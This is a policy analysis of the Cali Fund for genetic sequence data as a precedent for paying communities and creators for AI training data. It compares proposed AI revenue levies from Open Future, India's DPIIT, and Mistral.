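The most serious objection to using the Cali Fund as a model comes from Thomas, who also values it as a precedent. Thomas argues in Bot Populi that companies once had to negotiate with the provider of a sample but can now work from the digitised sequence and "pay into a general fund". Thomas calls this "a retrograde step" because it breaks the direct link between the people who look after a resource and the company that exploits it. Inf'OGM similarly accuses companies of wanting to use the fund to widen the loopholes that let them avoid prior consent.

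The fund may make the loophole more respectable, because a company with a certificate could say it had paid its fair share even if the community where the sample came from would have refused. The loophole existed before the fund, since Guinea lost its bargaining power a decade before the Cali agreement. A country can still forbid publication when it hands over a sample.

Direct agreements can secure consent at the start, but a payment tied to particular products still runs into the tracing problem. The British company Basecamp Research trains its models on a private database, built largely through agreements with communities, national parks and environmental agencies. It promises them a share of the profits if a product succeeds. Bot Populi objects that the communities must trust Basecamp to work out which data led to which product inside a model that no outsider can inspect. Much of the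 company's present value also comes from the data collection itself, which attracts investors, and the communities get no share of that value. Thomas says Basecamp has paid a small amount into the Cali Fund, but the company was not among the three contributors reported in October 2026.

Many authors have more to lose from a compulsory payment pool than the providers of published genetic sequences do. A community whose sequence is already in a public database has little practical power to refuse its use, so a pool gives it a chance of some money when it would otherwise get none. A novelist in a country where AI training requires permission can refuse or hold out for a better price. A compulsory pool would take that power away in return for a payment that might be very small.

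### The New Delhi roundtable

Participants made these arguments at a roundtable on 17 February 2026, which IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and development, convened alongside the India AI Impact Summit. They included lawyers, artists and researchers from several continents, and they met in the name of a UNESCO network of civil society groups and academics. IT for Change's event report, *Cultural Rights, Innovation, and Development in the AI moment* (2026), uses footnotes to identify who made most of the points, so readers can see how many people discussed the fund.

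According to the report, Gopakumar criticised intellectual property law for ignoring that people build knowledge collectively and in small steps, and found access and benefit-sharing "a more promising alternative". But he described the Cali Fund as limited, voluntary and less responsive to national sovereignty and community control. He wanted the law to recognise communities as legal persons so that they could defend their own data, and he wanted the state to play a key role. Both the favourable view of benefit-sharing and the criticism of the fund are therefore one person's views, although the organisers included part of his argument in their conclusions.

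Thomas, who made the other contribution by video link, said that the fund acknowledges that users of sequence data should return benefits, but that pooled compensation may weaken communities' say over how others use their resources. Thomas also asked whether demanding a share of the proceeds distracts from keeping innovation itself public.

Several other participants shared that last worry without mentioning the fund. Akshat Agarwal, a lawyer, argued that copyright protects particular works, while AI threatens whole creative occupations, so paying for works would not save the jobs. Agarwal pointed to Nepal, where mandatory fees from users of folk culture support the tradition instead of individual artists. The Cali Fund takes a similar approach but does not require users to pay. Jai Vipra of Cornell University drew on Thomas Paine's idea that landowners owe the community a rent, and proposed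 redistributing the value that AI companies gain by enclosing society's intellectual capacity. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, preferred a levy on AI services once they are in use.

The organisers concluded that benefit-sharing rules and authors' moral rights had "some role" in protecting artists and living traditions in the short term, but that compensation alone would not keep innovation public. They wanted source communities to help set the terms on which companies turn shared knowledge into data, and to have a right to opt out. They also suggested pooling mandatory fees from private users to fund, for example, scholarships and cultural institutions. Their proposal would pool payments as the Cali Fund does, but would add mandatory payment and community consent, which the Fund lacks. The organisers did not explain how a community could opt out of a model that a developer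 had already trained.

### A global framework for AI training data

Two months earlier, IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice had set out a broader plan in their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), addressed to a UN expert body on the right to development. The submission calls for a global framework that would treat data as a "knowledge commons". Three of the framework's four elements are borrowed from existing law or proposals.

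| Element | What it would require | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish sufficiently detailed summaries of their training data | The EU's AI Act |
| Provenance | Countries adopt common standards for recording where training data came from and how developers use it | The UN's high-level advisory body on AI |
| Preferential access | Communities whose data contributed significantly to a model get free or favourable use of it | UNESCO's expert group on AI and culture |
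| Benefit-sharing | Communities receive an equitable share of revenue from models trained on their data | None given |

The benefit-sharing element is the closest to the Cali Fund but would work differently. The framework would send revenue to "the relevant communities", so someone would have to decide which communities are relevant and how much each contributed. Provenance records would help identify the communities. They could show, for example, that a developer had used 500 hours of recorded speech in a particular language, but not how much of the company's revenue came from those recordings.

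Preferential access avoids much of this difficulty. A developer could give the speakers of a language free use of a model without putting a price on their recordings, because it would only need to know that the recordings were in the training data. But free access is of little use to people who lack a good internet connection or whose language the model handles badly.

In June 2026 the UNESCO network published a longer brief, IT for Change's *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons*, based partly on the roundtable and on focus groups in Africa, the Asia-Pacific and the Ibero-American region. It presents global rules for training data as one part of a programme that also includes public AI infrastructure and redistributing money to support shared culture and knowledge. The organisers commissioned Thomas's Bot Populi article to inform the brief. The article brought the Cali Fund into the discussion,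 but the brief's framework came from elsewhere.

### Who names the fund

Few people in this debate mention the Cali Fund. Thomas, the main advocate of using it as a precedent for AI, proposes extending or adapting it to data on soil, water, climate and wildlife, and also cites it in support of payment for creative works. Gopakumar mentions it mainly to criticise it. Neither proposes copying its rules unchanged.

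African contributors have suggested other models for sharing benefits. At the 2025 forum, Govender suggested the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement, as a possible model for sharing language data. The protocol relies on permission and negotiated terms, so the resulting system would be very different from the Cali Fund. In the same session, Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, argued that asking communities for consent is not enough and that they should own their data. She favoured the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which sets different conditions for users depending on where they are and includes benefit-sharing obligations. Such a licence can work for a new collection of recordings, because the community can set terms before anyone downloads it, but it does not help with data that developers have already copied. The Latin American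 speakers in New Delhi, Pavarin and Laura Mantilla-León of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, talked about dependence on foreign technology and the value of community-run AI, but the event report does not connect either of them with the fund.

Some of the best-known work on "AI benefit-sharing" concerns a different question. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, propose redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Their abstract mentions neither the Cali Fund nor the CBD. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly uses the term for efforts to widen access to AI's benefits by sharing computing power, opening up AI systems or transferring some of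 the proceeds. On this view, a country could deserve help because it is poor or has little access to AI, even if none of its data went into a model. The argument from the Cali Fund is based on what people contributed, so a rich country would also have a claim if its data were used.

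## Levies on AI revenue that follow a similar logic, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, a European think tank, an Indian government committee and a French AI company each proposed charging AI developers a share of their revenue for the material used to train their models. These schemes would pool the money, as the Cali Fund does, but this similarity does not show that the fund inspired them. A levy counts as derived from the fund only if its author says so, and the proposers start from problems in copyright and the economics of information. The closest link between the levies and the fund is that the Bot Populi series commissioned for IT for Change's brief includes articles by Jim Thomas and by Paul Keller, who designed the earliest of these levies.

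### Keller's levy on AI services

In *Beyond AI and copyright*, a white paper for the think tank Open Future, Keller (2025) proposed a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Keller was concerned more with the supply of information than with infringement, and warned that a few companies were gaining control over access to knowledge while the institutions that produce it were losing their income. The levy would support creators and rightholders, public broadcasters, libraries and museums, open content platforms, and publicly run AI systems. Keller did not set a rate, and a legislature would have to make the levy compulsory.

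The company would pay when it sells an AI service rather than when it trains the model. Keller explained this choice in Bot Populi in 2026. During training, nobody knows whether the model will earn anything, and negotiating over each work would cost too much. Once the service is on the market, the authorities can measure its revenue.

In the same article, Keller set three conditions for any such levy. First, the money must reach people and institutions outside the copyright system, because developers also trained on old books, open research, digitised library collections and posts by people who never expected payment. Second, part of it must fund public AI models, datasets and services, since a levy that only compensated contributors would leave the same few companies in control. Third, research and open-source development must be exempt. Charging at the point of sale meets much of the third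 condition, because a university that trains a model and gives it away has no sales.

The first two conditions draw on the same levy revenue. Public AI needs expensive computing power, and Keller accepts that a levy could pay for only part of it. Any revenue spent on computing power would not be available for libraries or authors.

Keller also limits the levy's scope, arguing that news publishers should still be able to set terms when a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, and that licensing may suit music and film better than a levy.

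### India's compulsory licence

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the country's copyright office, published the most detailed government proposal in December 2025. An eight-member committee considered a text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy works for computer analysis without permission. In DPIIT's *One Nation, One License, One Payment* (2025), the majority rejected this exception for commercial use because it would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". The committee also rejected purely voluntary licensing, according to the EU IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

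It proposed a mandatory blanket licence instead. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access, such as a book they have bought, a database they subscribe to or a public web page. Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* explains that copyright owners could not opt out but would receive a compulsory royalty. The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports that developers would start paying only when they launched a commercial product.

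The committee left the rate to a government-appointed panel. Companies and rightholders could challenge the panel's decisions in court. Vajiram & Ravi's *One Nation One Licence*, a summary of the paper, describes the likely royalty as a flat percentage of gross global revenue from commercial AI systems, with a review every three years. Developers would also owe royalties for past training. A new central body, CRCAT, would collect the money and pass it to rightholders who had registered their works. Its members would be organisations, one for each class of work, and it could later cover unorganised sectors.

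Global revenue is an ambitious base for one country's levy. India has some reason to want it, because many Indians use chatbots without paying, so a charge on Indian sales alone might raise little. But if 20 countries each took 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, the company would owe 20% of that revenue. The Cali Fund also counts worldwide revenue, but it asks each company for one contribution rather than one per country.

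The proposal has since stalled. The department extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*. The committee had promised a second paper, on authorship and copyright in AI outputs, by that month. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* reported on 4 October 2026 that the committee had still not prepared it.

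Meanwhile, a court gave developers a reason to resist the licence. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, which ANI accuses of training on its articles without permission. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright. The judge held, provisionally and on the facts of ANI's case, that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, a use that copyright law permits without payment. Thyagarajan points out in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the ruling does not mean developers can never need a licence.

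Parliament could still pass the committee's scheme, but developers will not want to pay a royalty for permission that the courts may give them for free. The judge's reasoning does help the committee a little. The court said that needing licences from many sources would make it uneconomic to develop a language model, and a single national licence would avoid that problem.

### Mistral's European levy

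In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, reflecting their use of public online content. He made the proposal in the Financial Times, in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that the company had in mind 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue. Electron Libre's *Mistral proposes a fund for culture* gives 3 to 5%, but AFP's figure comes directly from the company.

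The money would go into a central European fund for new content and for Europe's cultural sectors. In return, developers would no longer be liable for training on material accessible on the web. Creators and AI companies could still sign agreements for other uses.

Mistral has an interest in this exchange. EU copyright law lets companies mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner opts out, and Mensch argues that this system is unworkable and puts European developers at a disadvantage to American and Chinese ones. A month before the article, the French news site Mediapart accused Mistral of training on copyrighted books, including Harry Potter. Mistral answered that it respects opt-outs but that popular works are copied so often online that they are hard to exclude completely.

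Still, the proposal shows that a company might pay for protection from legal claims. Mensch's levy would settle the claims that worry AI developers most, at least in Europe. By contrast, drug companies complain that a Cali Fund certificate does not protect them from national claims over the same data.

The French music rights society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea, while producers preferred voluntary licences, according to Electron Libre. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that, in recommendations adopted earlier that month, the European Parliament called for fair payment for AI's use of copyrighted work, including past use, but rejected a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment. Members favoured voluntary collective licences for each sector, with a right for owners to keep their works out of training.

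### Why Open Future tied its levy to training

On 10 November 2026 Open Future published *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a new design that draws on both Keller's white paper and Mistral's call. A company would owe a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying access to AI models trained on publicly available content, though the think tank has not proposed a rate. Payment would still begin with a commercial sale, as in Keller's levy, but it would now be remuneration for training. Rightholders would have a legal claim to it that they could not sign away.

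In exchange, owners of publicly available works would lose the right to exclude them from training. Collecting societies would manage the claims and pass most of the money to creators and rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

The new design probably reflects its audience, since Open Future wrote the paper for a copyright consultation that the European Commission opened in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI developers to use protected works. Open Future argues that these aims conflict as long as owners and developers negotiate one deal at a time, since such deals mostly involve the largest firms on each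 side. A payment tied to training lets the EU remove the opt-out and compensate owners for losing it within the same body of law. It may also be easier to adopt than a tax, because EU countries must agree unanimously on tax measures but can usually pass copyright law by qualified majority.

The change has drawbacks by Keller's own standards. Earlier in 2026 Keller had written that payment schemes within copyright had "proven politically intractable everywhere". The new design only partly meets the condition about reaching beyond copyright, through the smaller share, and public AI is no longer among the recipients. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, stayed closer to the original idea. Its *Key Issues* (2026), a list of positions for the same consultation, supports a levy for a general "open information ecosystem fund" with no remuneration right.

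Open Future developed the design in consultation with Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, though it says the proposal is its own. It has not yet decided where to draw the line for open models or how to count a company's use of a model that the company does not charge for separately.

### How the schemes compare

None of the four AI schemes was law by early December 2026, so the table compares one operating fund with four proposals.

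| Scheme | What triggers payment | Rate | Legal force | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund | Direct or indirect use of public genetic sequence data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Voluntary | Larger companies in listed sectors | Conservation, mainly in developing countries, with at least half meant for indigenous peoples and local communities |
| Keller's levy | Sale of AI services | Not set | Compulsory if enacted | Commercial AI providers, with research and open-source development exempt | Creators, libraries, public broadcasters, open platforms and public AI |
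| Indian working paper | Commercial launch of a model trained on copyrighted works | Not set; probably a flat share of global revenue | Compulsory if enacted, with no opt-out | AI developers, including for past training | Registered rightholders |
| Mistral's levy | Offering AI models commercially in Europe | 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue | Compulsory if enacted | European and foreign providers | New content and Europe's cultural sectors |
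| Open Future's mechanism | Commercial supply of model access in the EU | Not set; a share of EU revenue | Compulsory if enacted, with no opt-out for public content | European and foreign providers | Mostly creators and rightholders, with a fixed share for libraries, open projects and public broadcasters |

The choice between profit and revenue matters a great deal for AI companies, which can have very large sales and still lose money because they spend so much on computing power. Suppose an AI company has $20 billion in revenue and no profit, and uses genetic sequence data, so that the Cali Fund's request applies to it. The fund lets the company choose between 1% of its profit, which is nothing, and 0.1% of its revenue, which is $20 million, so it would owe nothing. A levy of 1% of revenue would cost it $200 million, and Mistral's upper figure of 1.5% would cost $300 million.

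Those sums apply only if the levy covers all the company's sales. If the company earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a 1% levy on EU revenue would raise $50 million.

A revenue levy is also unfair, because it doesn't depend on what a company can afford. At 1% of revenue, a business with a 5% profit margin gives up a fifth of its profit, while one with a 50% margin gives up a fiftieth. The hypothetical company above would have to borrow the money or raise it from investors. A size threshold like the Cali Fund's would protect small developers, but a large company that loses money would still have to pay.

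### How market access could bind foreign companies

The Cali Fund depends on governments to turn its request for payment into law, and the United States is outside the treaty. A levy on sales does not need a foreign government's agreement. The EU already requires foreign manufacturers to meet its safety rules to sell there, and it could make payment a condition of selling AI services in the same way. An American developer with European customers would then owe money even if it trained its model in Texas. If it refused, regulators could fine it, pursue its European assets or eventually stop it from selling in the EU.

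Copyright alone may not cover training abroad, because it generally applies country by country. A European author may have no European claim against a company that made its copies in America. Szpunar (2026) discussed whether EU law can protect works against training abroad in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which advised the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. But the opinion treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on the publisher's articles, so the court may leave the issue open. Open Future avoids the issue by having a sale in the EU trigger the payment, wherever the training took place.

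A British proposal, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), would similarly allow AI training and deployment in Britain only on enforceable conditions, including compulsory payment. It calls this "conditional participation in the UK AI market".

This power depends on the size of the market. A company would give up a lot by leaving the EU, but it might withdraw from a small country that asked for 1% of its revenue. Many of the countries with the strongest complaints about uncompensated data would therefore have to act together, or persuade a larger market to share what it collects. Even the EU would face difficulties, because a company that builds AI into an office package could attribute most of the price to the other software, and the US government has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

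### Consent, small payments and who gets the money

Rightholders object most strongly to losing the right to refuse. The Indian licence and Open Future's mechanism remove that right for much of the material they cover, and Mistral's liability shield would have a similar effect. The Indian think tank Takshashila argues in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) that the Indian plan would slow innovation and fail creators. It recommends an opt-out for public data and commercial licences for private datasets.

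The usual reply is that getting permission for every work is impractical at the scale of AI training. A study reported by PYMNTS concluded that relying on voluntary licences risks high costs and too little training data, while exceptions without payment weaken the incentive to create. Open Future adds that owners could still keep their work out of the scheme by putting it behind a paywall. A paywall would suit a newspaper with subscribers better than a poet who wants to be read for free, and it would not help an author whose book others have already copied across the web. Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright* warns that foreign rightholders might also stop licensing content into India, which would hurt students and readers there.

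In Australia, AI companies have proposed a weaker form of payment. They offered to contribute to a fund for creatives each year in return for a text and data mining exemption (So, 2026, *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). Josephine Johnston, head of Australia's Copyright Agency, replied that a fund would leave creators' rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse". A legal claim like the one Open Future proposes would largely address her concern about largesse, but Mistral's plan would not, because it would pay into a cultural fund without giving individual creators any right to the money.

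Flat rates may also give each creator very little. If the hypothetical company's $200 million were split equally among a million registered creators, each would get $200 a year. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit, equal to seven and a half years of that levy, although the case concerned pirated copies of books and not training in general. Supporters of a levy can reply that most creators now receive nothing, that the payments would recur and grow with the industry, and that a legislature could set a higher rate. Keller proposes funding institutions instead of dividing the money into tiny payments. This makes better use of small sums but will not satisfy authors who regard the money as wages they are owed.

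The criticism that matters most to the Global South is about who would receive the money. Keller wrote in Bot Populi that organised rightholders from the Global North dominate the copyright debate, and that a levy paid out through their existing structures would reproduce the imbalance. Collecting societies can pass money to sister organisations abroad, but this mainly helps countries whose creators are already well organised. The Indian plan would keep more money in India, but a folk singer who belongs to no society and has registered nothing might wait years for a share.

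Mistral's fund would spend its money on European culture, although developers have trained their models on work from around the world. Open Future's proposal would also give a share to libraries and open projects, but it reserves no money for other regions. Earlier in the year, Keller asked what share of a levy should go to shared cultural institutions across borders rather than stay where governments collect it. None of the four schemes gives a figure. The Cali Fund directs most of its money to poorer countries, but it has almost none to distribute.
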